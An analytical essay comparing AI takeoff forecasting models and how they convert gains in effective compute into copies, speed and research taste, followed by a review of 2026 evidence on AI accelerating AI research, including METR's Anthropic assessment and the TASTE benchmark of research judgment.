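A ten-billionfold rise in effective compute would produce an enormous collective of AI agents only if developers used the gain to run more copies, and they could instead use it to train better models. Effective compute is a single number, so anyone who forecasts its growth still has to decide how many copies, how much speed and how much quality that growth will produce. Davidson and Houlden make this conversion differently from the AI Futures Project, and both groups' forecasts depend heavily on it.

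### What a tenfold gain can buy

A company with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many copies of its current model, or it can train a new model with ten times the computation. Better software can also be used for either purpose, but it tends to reduce the computation needed for training more than the computation needed to run the model. Davidson and Houlden explain that when an algorithm cuts the computation needed to train a model of a given ability to a quarter, the computation needed to run it typically falls to between a half and a quarter. If the saving comes from a smaller model, each example takes less computation and training requires fewer examples, but only the first of these reduces the computation needed to run the model. A tenfold gain in training efficiency may therefore allow only about three times as many copies.

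In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that once AI systems match top human researchers, a tenfold software gain could provide three times as many copies, each 1.25 times as fast and about 1.2 standard deviations better within its profession. His median guess is that six such gains will occur in the first year after AI takes over AI research. That would turn 20,000 AI researchers running at 50 times human speed into 20 million running at 200 times human speed, each about 6 standard deviations above the best humans.

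The figure for quality is based on some data. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5 on exams designed for people, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. The link between brain size and IQ suggests a gain of 2 to 6 standard deviations for each tenfold increase, and the Go program AlphaGo Zero suggests 2 to 4. These estimates differ several-fold, and none measures research taste.

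### Counting better models as extra workers

Davidson and Houlden measure speed, collective and quality gains in one unit, the number of AI copies working in parallel. In their model, software doubles whenever an improvement helps research as much as doubling the number of copies would. Halving the compute needed to run a model counts as one doubling. Making a model faster or smarter counts as the number of doublings in copies that would be equally useful.

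They use this unit to simulate the feedback loop behind a software intelligence explosion. Whether the loop speeds up depends on the *returns parameter*, r. It is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Each doubling of software takes

2^(p × (1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before. Here p is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the number of parallel workers doubles. Its median value of 0.3 combines the parallelization penalty with the shortage of experiment compute. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and if r is below 1, each takes more.

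The estimate of r starts from Epoch AI's data on computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for every doubling of researchers. Davidson and Houlden then adjust it five times:

| Adjustment | Change | Resulting r |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision data | none | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also allows better models | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training run | × 1.45 | 4 |
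| Experiment compute no longer grows | × 0.75 | 3 |
| No larger hardware brings new easy discoveries | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Improvements get harder to find before AI takes over research | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The adjustment for better models converts gains in quality into an equivalent number of extra copies. Davidson and Houlden estimate that doubling training efficiency is worth two doublings of the workforce. Half a doubling comes from running the model with less compute, and the other one and a half come from the model being better. Small machine-learning experiments suggest a total of about 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5.

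Whether progress accelerates depends on this step. If a doubling of training efficiency were worth just one doubling of workers, the final r would be about 0.6 instead of 1.2, and progress would slow down. Using the lower of the two sources' estimates, r would be about 1.0, and using the higher, about 1.5.

As a check, Davidson and Houlden estimate r from running costs alone, to avoid putting a value on better models. They get between 1 and 2, which they consider broadly consistent with 1.2. However, this calculation leaves out all three downward adjustments in the table, which would reduce the range to about 0.3 to 0.6. The check therefore doesn't show that progress would accelerate without the conversion from quality to copies.

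### What the workers model predicts

In the model, r falls as software approaches the limit of what any algorithm could achieve. Davidson and Houlden put this limit 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the AI that first automates research. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in 30 years of learning, while training the AI might take 10²⁸, so AI would have to improve by about four orders of magnitude to learn as efficiently as people do. The rest of the range is their guess at how far algorithms could surpass the brain. For example, a brain has perhaps 100 trillion connections but takes in about a billion data points in 30 years, so a smaller network with more data might match it using far less computation.

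Their simulations give a 57% chance that software gains alone will produce at least three years of AI progress within one year, and an 18% chance that they will produce at least ten. The chances of the same progress within four months are 41% and 12%. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, including the contribution from more chips. Software provides about half of that progress, so three years of progress from software alone requires about six years' worth of software gains.

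In a run with every input at its median, software doubles every three months before the new AI researchers arrive. They make this eight times as fast, so the first doubling takes 11 days. The doublings shorten to just under 10 days, then lengthen again as r falls below 1. Software doubles about 26 times in the first year, which is a little over three years of AI progress. If the pace had stayed at eight times the old one, software would have doubled 32 times, for four years of progress. The acceleration in this run therefore comes from the initial arrival of the AI researchers, and the feedback loop adds nothing to the year's total.

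Davidson and Houlden use Greenblatt's mix to describe what such progress might produce. Six years' worth, or a millionfold gain in effective compute, could turn 30,000 expert-level AIs running at 30 times human speed into 30 million superintelligent ones running at 120 times human speed. They therefore convert quality into copies at one rate to calculate the pace of progress, then convert back at a different rate. By their own rate, a tenfold gain in training efficiency is worth 100 times as many workers. Greenblatt's mix is worth that much only if a quality improvement of 1.2 standard deviations is as useful as about 23 times as many workers.

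### The dispute over units

AI Futures Project objects that efficiency trends mostly show how much compute AI needs to reach a fixed level of performance. They don't directly measure new abilities, which earlier models may not have had with any amount of compute. It grants that Davidson and Houlden adjust for this, but considers the number of parallel workers a much less natural unit than the quality of research taste.

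The main argument for Davidson and Houlden's choice is that efficiency has a historical record, while research taste has no comparable one. Researchers can estimate r by comparing the growth of a field's workforce with the fall in the computation needed for a given task, without having to estimate each underlying process separately.

Davidson also answers the objection that no number of average researchers could replace a genius. The exchange rate only has to hold for small improvements, such as how many average researchers would be as useful as one slightly better researcher. If each further improvement speeds up research by the same proportion, the model can keep representing better judgment as extra "workers". Trammell's ceiling on parallel work would apply to literal copies, but not necessarily to these "workers". Davidson accepts that converting quality into copies and letting copies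 help without limit are both unrealistic, and he hopes that the two errors roughly cancel.

This answer is reasonable, but the rate is uncertain. The model's median values imply that a tenfold gain in effective compute makes research about 4 times as fast. Davidson estimated a speedup of only 2.2 times when he combined AI 2027's survey of researchers with Greenblatt's estimate of how much compute separates a weaker expert from a stronger one.

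### The AI Futures Model step by step

The AI Futures Model keeps coding and taste separate. It calculates the pace of software progress in five steps.

1. **Coding labour.** As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks and does them more efficiently. The model combines human and AI work on all tasks into total coding labour, L. Progress on one task makes up only slightly for a lack of progress on another, so the tasks that AI can't do hold back the rest.

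2. **The discount for parallel work.** The model raises L to the power λ, about 0.5.

3. **Experiments.** Coding labour and experiment compute, C, together determine how many experiments the company can carry out:

   X = [a × (C^0.65)^ρ + (1 − a) × (L^λ)^ρ]^(1/ρ).

The weight a lies between 0 and 1, and ρ is about −0.155. Because ρ is negative, unlimited coding labour can't produce unlimited experiments. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland recalls that infinite coding labour would speed up research about 15-fold. The 90% range is roughly 2- to 200-fold.

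4. **Taste.** Research effort is X multiplied by the company's research taste, T. Doubling taste doubles the value of each experiment, so it helps as much as doubling the number of experiments.

5. **Software.** Research effort improves software efficiency, S, but further improvements get harder to find:

   rate of change of S = S^(1 − β) × T × X.

   A higher β means that ideas run out faster.

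Better software raises effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by S. That in turn improves both coding and taste, and the cycle repeats.

In the AI Futures Model, extra coding labour can increase research effort only up to a limit. Beyond that, only better taste or more computing power can increase it. Davidson and Houlden instead assume that unlimited labour would eventually bring unlimited speed, even with a fixed supply of chips.

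### When better taste is enough

A *taste-only singularity* occurs if improvements in taste alone keep accelerating AI progress, without new chips or further gains from better coding. AI Futures Project tests for this by assuming that AI has fully automated research and by ignoring the ultimate limits of intelligence.

The result depends on two numbers. One is β. The other, m, is the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles. If only taste and software change, software grows at a rate proportional to

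S^(m − β),

so growth accelerates if m is greater than β. Each doubling of taste then takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the one before.

In the median case of December 2025, β was 0.315 and m was 0.248. At those values, making software ten times as efficient requires about 2.1 times as much accumulated research but improves taste only 1.8-fold. Because taste improves more slowly than difficulty grows, each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last. The ratio m/β, which plays the same role as Davidson and Houlden's r, is 0.79, compared with their 1.2.

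The uncertainty is large. AI Futures Project found that successive doublings got faster in 38% of its simulations. In 17%, they sped up at least as sharply as in the AI 2027 model, where each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last. It attributes most of the difference between the two models to taste improving more slowly in these simulations. It estimated how fast taste improves from how quickly AI systems had passed through the human range on other measures.

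AI can still become superintelligent without a taste-only singularity, because more chips and better coding also help. The model gives a 38% chance that AI will get from a superhuman coder to superintelligence as fast as AI 2027's median. Its median simulation takes about five years to go from an Automated Coder to superintelligence, while Lifland's own median in the AXRP interview is two years. He expects a faster takeoff partly because AI could also speed up chip design and production, which the model leaves out.

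### The 2026 changes

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. This changed his estimate of when takeoff might begin, but not how the model converts compute into taste.

The August 2026 update did change the conversion. After seeing early results from P-Zero Research's new test of research taste, Lifland raised his estimate of how fast AI taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale, and the ratio between the best and the median researcher's taste from 3.7 to 4. Both numbers affect m. The last column below shows the combined effect of these changes if β and everything else keep their December values.

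| Forecaster | Speed of taste improvement | Best researcher's taste relative to the median | Each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 20% longer |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 2.3 | 4 | 7% longer |
| Halstead, August 2026 | 2.69 | 4.35 | 8% shorter |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 3 | 4 | 11% shorter |

Three people who share a model and much of the same evidence therefore disagree about taste enough to fall on different sides of the threshold between progress speeding up and slowing down in the model.

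AI Futures Project also began to simulate the training of each new leading model. Previously, a software discovery immediately improved the simulated company's AI. Now the company must first train a model that uses the discovery, which makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. Retraining made little difference in Davidson and Houlden's takeoff model, which assumes that training runs keep getting shorter.

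### A hundredfold gain as copies and as taste

Suppose effective compute rises a hundredfold after AI has taken over AI research. If the company can use the whole gain to run 100 times as many copies, and λ is 0.5, useful labour rises by a factor of 100^0.5, or 10. If it instead uses the gain to train a better model and runs the same number of copies, taste improves by a factor of 100^0.248, or about 3.1.

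The two figures measure different things, so the larger one for copies doesn't mean that copies speed up research more. Taste multiplies the value of every experiment, while extra labour has to share a fixed supply of experiment compute. Davidson and Houlden account for that shortage by taking the square root of the gain in labour. On that assumption, ten times the labour makes research only 3.2 times as fast, almost exactly the same speedup as the better model.

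The table also includes Greenblatt's mix, in which a hundredfold gain gives 9 times the copies, 1.56 times the speed and 2.4 standard deviations of quality. The table converts standard deviations into taste using the AI Futures Model's December figures.

| Use of the hundredfold gain | Useful labour | Taste | Pace of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| All copies | 10 times | unchanged | 3.2 times |
| All taste | unchanged | 3.1 times | 3.1 times |
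| Greenblatt's mix | 4.7 times | 2.8 times | 6 times |

The mix does best mainly because Greenblatt's exchange rate is more favourable, giving nearly as much taste as spending the whole gain on a better model, plus many more copies. The row for copies may also overstate the speedup. If the gain comes from smaller models, the company might be able to run only 10 times as many copies, which would make research about 1.8 times as fast.

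Whether a forecaster treats a gain as copies or as taste may hardly matter early in a takeoff, but it matters a great deal later. A second hundredfold gain spent on taste multiplies the pace by 3.1 again, for a total of nearly 10, and a third brings the total to about 30. In the AI Futures Model, coding labour could never provide a 30-fold speedup if its limit is near the 15-fold figure that Lifland recalls.

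### A forecast without taste

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a model that Thomas Kwa built to see how much of the forecast still holds without a separate estimate of taste. It has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. It assumes that AI does the tasks it can automate so quickly that they never delay research. The tasks left to people therefore limit the speedup, as in Amdahl's law.

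In Kwa's model, the share of automated tasks approaches 100% but never reaches it. Even so, the median simulation passes 99% in 2032, and in most simulations research output is 300 to 3,000 times its starting level by 2035. Kwa's assumptions are cautious in some ways, but they include several years of rapid growth in computing power.

A very large acceleration therefore doesn't require superhuman taste, as long as the supply of chips keeps growing. Kwa presents the model as a forecast of when AI will automate research, and says takeoff after that could be faster if superhuman taste makes AI development far more efficient. METR notes that his model can't produce progress that keeps accelerating unless its inputs also keep accelerating.

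### Does taste keep growing beyond the best humans?

The AI Futures Model assumes that each standard deviation of improvement multiplies research taste by the same factor, even far above the best humans. With the December figures, a SIAR 9.3 standard deviations above the median researcher would have about 51 times the median's taste. No known researcher is that far above the median, so nobody can check the figure directly.

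Lifland and his colleagues have some survey evidence for the assumption. They asked 12 people about differences in taste and compared the gain per standard deviation near the top with the gain per standard deviation over the whole upper half. The ratio was 1.01 if the respondents had 1,000 researchers in mind and 0.95 if they had 100. Taste therefore seems to rise about as steeply near the top as it does across the upper half. But the evidence is weak because the sample is so small, and it covers only human researchers.

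The model slows the growth of taste as it approaches an ultimate limit, but the location of that limit is also a guess. In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt warns that returns could diminish sharply just beyond the best humans, even if there is no sign of this among them. But he also thinks the best Go program that developers could build today would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. Go shows that skill can extend far beyond the human range, but AI research provides far fewer results to learn from than Go does.

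### Is a company's taste the average of its researchers'?

The AI Futures Model sets a company's taste equal to the average taste of its researchers, after AIs have replaced every human they outperform. Under the December assumptions, the average taste of a human staff is only about 1.09 times the median. Replacing the whole staff with AIs as good as the best researcher would raise the company's taste about 3.4-fold.

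Averaging researchers' taste probably gives too little weight to the best people, because a company can let them set the research direction for everyone else. If the best researcher already made every important choice, equally good AIs would add almost nothing to the company's taste. Real companies are somewhere between that case and a simple average. AI 2027 adjusts for this by taking a square root, which would reduce the 3.7-fold difference to 1.9-fold.

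Averaging researchers' taste may also credit AI with progress too early. An AI that replaces the weakest tenth of researchers raises the average, even if none of those researchers chose a major experiment. The forecasters considered a different way of combining people's taste but ran out of time. The problem mainly affects the size of the initial speedup and the years before AI does all the research. After that it matters less, because the researchers are copies with the same taste.

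### Does taste need fresh experiments?

In the AI Futures Model, AI taste depends only on effective compute, so a company could improve its AI's taste many times over without giving it more experiments to learn from. This would be odd if taste is largely knowledge of what has worked before.

On that view, taste consists of rules of thumb that researchers learn from experiments, and it loses value as research moves on. A researcher who knows which changes help today's models may have poor instincts about models that work differently. Textbooks and interviews with experts could give an AI a large initial boost, but that knowledge would also go out of date. A software intelligence explosion would make the problem worse by changing the models very quickly while experiment compute stayed fixed.

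Better software could partly solve this by reducing the compute each experiment needs or by helping AI learn more from each result. Some research instincts, such as noticing when a test is too noisy to trust, may also stay useful for a long time. The size of the problem depends on how quickly old lessons stop applying. If they last through many generations of models, effective compute may predict taste well enough. If they last for only a few, m will be lower than the forecasters assume during the fastest part of a takeoff, and a taste-only singularity could stall soon after it starts.

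## Which of the three have AI systems reached by late 2026?

By late 2026, AI systems produce text far faster than people can, and laboratories run thousands of copies of them at once. The systems' judgment is harder to assess, because tests of research taste give conflicting results. These systems are not superintelligent in Bostrom's sense, because all three of his definitions require broad ability as well as speed, numbers or skill.

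### Raw speed and sheer numbers

People speak at about 150 words a minute, or a little over three tokens a second. GPT-5.6 Sol generates up to 750 tokens a second, which is more than 200 times as fast. That is well above the factor of 30 in AI 2027's milestones but far below the factor of 10,000 in Bostrom's example. The comparison is crude, because people don't put every thought into words, and a model may write thousands of tokens to reach a conclusion that an expert sees immediately. Current systems can also do only part of an AI researcher's job at this speed.

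OpenAI reportedly used 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, enough to staff a sizeable company. But that number doesn't show how much the agents helped one another, and success in mathematics doesn't mean they would succeed in other fields.

The public also sees less of this than the laboratories do. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an offhand estimate by the forecaster Peter Wildeford that AI companies use something like 10,000 times as much computing power to run their own models as outsiders do. Even a much smaller gap would let a company get results from a model that its customers can't.

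### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of how much AI speeds up AI research. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimate that progress is roughly twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

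Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. If METR includes models from all developers, the figure falls to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

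This result depends heavily on unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. He also notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so the finding surprised at least some careful forecasters.

Outsiders can't check much of the argument, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's own estimates do support the conclusion, however. In August, Anthropic said publicly that the speedup had not yet reached a factor of 2, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, the company gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible.

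METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. But it found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers had seen "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

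The factor of 2 measures a whole company's progress, so it can't separate the three forms. Faster agents, more agents and better choices of experiment would all raise it, and so would more computing power for research.

### What a doubling implies about labour

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, has tried to work backwards from the doubling to the amount of help that researchers must be getting. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons in three steps:

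1. Capabilities improve through better software and through more training compute. If only software has sped up, it must have sped up by more than a factor of 2. For example, if software used to provide half of the growth, it must now improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
2. Software progress needs both labour and experiment compute. If they matter equally and compute is unchanged, labour has to rise by the square of the speedup, or 4- to 9-fold.
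3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra's rough estimate of the present uplift is therefore 10-fold.

Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12-fold, which Cotra considers a surprisingly good match, but such self-reports are weak evidence. When Anthropic's employees earlier reported a 4-fold gain from Mythos, Greenblatt thought the gain was very unlikely to be that large. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that he took the claim to mean that the company would be equally happy to lose all AI help if its technical staff could do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour.

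Cotra measures uplift in the same way. Her 10-fold figure means researchers get as much done as if they had ten days for every calendar day. She stresses that this is far more valuable than giving each researcher nine colleagues, and she doubts that Anthropic could have matched it through any amount of hiring. If λ, the exponent for parallel work, is 0.5, a 10-fold speedup is equivalent to having 100 times as many workers.

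But uplift is measured as speed, whatever causes it. A researcher could get a 10-fold uplift by directing fifty slow agents or by consulting a single very good adviser, so the figure is not evidence that the agents themselves work ten times as fast as people.

Extra research compute could also explain part of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in *training* compute was not the cause, but a company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas to test has good reason to buy more compute for experiments as well. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Greenblatt:

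software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

If AI multiplies labour and the company increases research compute by the same factor, 55% of the credit goes to labour. Multiplying METR's 80% by 55% gives AI a share of 44%.

The same formula changes Cotra's estimate. Making software progress 2.5 times as fast through labour alone takes about 5.3 times as much labour, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find. If research compute also rises, 2.5 times as much of both labour and compute is enough. So an uplift far below 10-fold could still produce the doubling.

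Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, and his argument is weaker if compute was hard to get. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of his post, says that crediting AI with the full 80% would require the cost of additional compute to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling. A steep rise doesn't seem impossible in a year of scarce chips. Data on Anthropic's actual spending on experiments would settle the question, but METR did not verify how the company divides its compute.

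### Execution and judgment at Anthropic

*When AI builds itself* (2026), from Anthropic's research institute, separates the engineering that carries out an idea from the judgment about which ideas to pursue. Its most striking numbers are about engineering. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic merged eight times as much code per engineer per day as in 2021–2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code without regard to quality.

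Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded 76% of the time on the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. It also reports results from a repeated internal test in which each new model has to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

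The second result must involve some good ideas, since writing code quickly isn't enough to produce a 52-fold improvement. But a program's running time is easy to measure, so a model can also try many changes and keep those that work, and the score doesn't show how many it tried.

The people who work with these systems describe a similar division. One researcher told METR, in a remark Barlark repeats, that only ideas and compute now held them back, not code. Another described trying ten ideas at once to see what works. A shortage of ideas would be strange if Claude were already much better than its users at choosing research directions. These are remarks by individuals, but they fit METR's finding that people still make the most important contributions to training. AI therefore seems to have added a great deal of speed and parallel labor at Anthropic, but much less judgment.

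### Ninety-two pairs of research proposals

Researchers have begun to test that judgment directly. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models prefer the same AI safety research proposals as experienced researchers do. The team began with 93 proposals that people had written for an Anthropic fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred the questions that might have motivated them, and the team edited the list and added questions of its own. Opus then wrote 135 new proposals in answer to 45 questions.

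Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each set alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could revise their scores. Before the discussions, a researcher's preferences matched those of others who had read the same proposals 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% among revised scores in which the researcher was strongly confident.

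The final test contains 92 pairs in which a confident researcher scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Other researchers agree with that researcher's preference an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed with it 60% of the time, and the results of the other 18 models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Those models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest on general benchmarks when the test came out in August.

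Even Fable's score is weak evidence of taste. A model with consistent preferences unrelated to the researchers' would score 60% or more about one time in 26. If all 19 models had such preferences, and these were also unrelated to one another, at least one model would score that high about half the time. Two other findings make luck a less likely explanation. Thinking for longer raised Fable's score from 48% to 60%, and raised it by the same amount in a version of the test where the model scored each proposal separately. No other model improved with more thinking in both versions.

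Fable agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs that answered different questions. If that figure comes from the same runs as the overall 60%, it agreed on only about 4 of the 18 pairs that answered the same question, which is worse than guessing. A likely reason, Baig and colleagues found, is that the models often judged how well a proposal answered its question, though the instructions told both models and people not to. Models gained 17 percentage points on the same-question pairs when they could not see the question. Part of the gap between models and researchers may therefore exist because the models did not follow the instructions, which better training might fix fairly easily.

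The models' judgments were also unstable. Swapping the order of two proposals could shift a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. When given examples of the researchers' earlier choices, the models often looked for shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher seemed to like.

### Why agreement can't reveal better judgment

TASTE counts every disagreement with the researchers as a mistake, so it can't identify a model that disagrees because it is right. Suppose that each researcher picks the better proposal equally often and that their mistakes are independent. An agreement rate of 77% then implies that each is right about 87% of the time:

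0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 0.77.

A perfect judge would score only 87%, because the answer key is wrong about the rest.

Real researchers share training and fashions, so their mistakes are probably not independent. If the answer key contained the same mistaken preference in 30% of the pairs, a perfect judge would score 70% and look worse than both the researchers and a model that had learned to copy the mistake. Keeping only pairs with confident judgments and large differences in score makes the key more reliable, but it also removes many of the close and disputed cases, where unusually good judgment would be most valuable.

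*TastyBench*, another test of research taste, uses the growth of a paper's citations instead of expert opinion. A model could in principle beat the experts on this test, since other researchers may later cite a paper that the experts would have dismissed. But citations also depend on how famous the researchers are and how many people work on the subject. Even perfect predictions of citation growth might reflect an understanding of academic fashion more than of which experiments people learn the most from.

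A third approach uses tasks with checkable answers. On such tasks, P-Zero Research found that Claude Opus 5 matches human experts, although the same model did no better than guessing on TASTE. Its judgment may be good where research has clear outcomes and poor where the value of a project is debatable. Alternatively, its judgment may be decent in both cases, and TASTE's answer key may be too noisy to show it. The first explanation seems likelier because developers can train models far more easily on clear outcomes, but 92 pairs are too few to rule out the second.

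### Time horizons, coding speedups and indexes

METR's best-known measure of AI progress is the *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes in 50% of attempts. Understanding AI lists estimates of 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

A 12-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not how long it works. In a passage quoted on the website Ftrain, Anthropic contrasts Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of nearly 5 hours with how long Anthropic's coding tool runs between human messages. Only one run in a thousand lasted more than about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns against comparing the two numbers directly, since the run times reflect how people use the product.

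A longer horizon can come from any of the three forms. Suppose a model gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, and one mistake ruins the task. It will complete a 69-step task about half the time. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon to 138 steps, although the model may be no better at judging which tasks are worth doing. Giving the original model five independent attempts and a reliable check raises the horizon to about 203 steps without improving the model.

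Coding speedups have a different problem, because AI changes what people choose to work on. Kwa (2026) calculated what Anthropic's eightfold increase in code would mean if each line were as good and as concise as before. All the economic models he tried implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions. The result depends heavily on those assumptions. If coding and everything else contribute equally to research, and each can partly replace the other, eight times the code gives 8^0.5, or 2.8, times the output. If half the new code is padding, output only doubles. If every project needs a fixed amount of code, eight times as much useful code means eight times as many projects.

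Timing people with and without AI used to avoid some of these assumptions, but it has become harder. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), its trials of coding speed are no longer reliable, partly because developers now run several agents at once. When a developer supervises several tasks at the same time, the time spent on one of them is a poor measure of speed. A reader commenting on Redwood Research's blog raises a similar objection to measuring the share of work that AI does. AI might do 90% of a company's tasks because the company has added many small tasks that nobody would have done before.

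An index of benchmarks also mixes gains from more computation with gains from better choices. Fable 5 gained 12 points on TASTE by thinking for longer, and the same model can get many different scores on other tests depending on how much computation it uses. If a company lets its newest model think for longer than the last one, its index will rise faster, even if the two models would make equally good choices with the same computing budget.

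### A test of judgment alone

A better test would score choices by their results and give every model the same time and computing budget. An organiser could collect 1,000 possible changes to how a small language model learns and run them all in advance. The organiser would give each run the same amount of compute, so nobody could do well just by picking bigger experiments, and repeat it several times to reduce the effect of luck. The results would have to be new, so that they weren't in any model's training data, and stay secret until after the test.

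Each model would then see random groups of 200 changes and choose from each group the change it expected to help most. It would get one attempt per group, a fixed deadline and a fixed amount of computation, with no help from other copies of itself. A larger model would have to think in fewer words, because each word takes more computation. Skill at coding would make no difference, since the organiser would already have run the experiments.

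The score could use the definition of taste from Lifland's draft model, in which a taste of T means choosing as well as a perfect judge who sees T random candidates. The best of T random candidates beats, on average, a fraction T/(T + 1) of the others. So if a model's choices beat a fraction q of their groups on average,

taste ≈ q/(1 − q).

A model that chooses at random beats half of each group and has a taste of 1. One whose choices beat 90% has a taste of 9, and one whose choices beat 98% has 49.

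Human experts could take the same test, and unlike TASTE, it would let a model outperform them. If the experts' taste measured 9 and a model's measured 49, the model would have found good experiments that the experts overlooked. Comparing people with models would be less strict than comparing two models, because nobody knows how much computation equals an hour of human thought.

The main weakness is that small training runs with quick results are the easiest part of AI research to judge. An organiser could repeat the best few hundred experiments with a much larger model to see whether the same judges still do well when small runs are misleading. Testing whether a model can propose good experiments, as well as recognise them, would cost more because the organiser would have to pay for a new set of runs every time a new model came out. Each model would propose the same number of experiments,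 and one coding agent would carry them all out.
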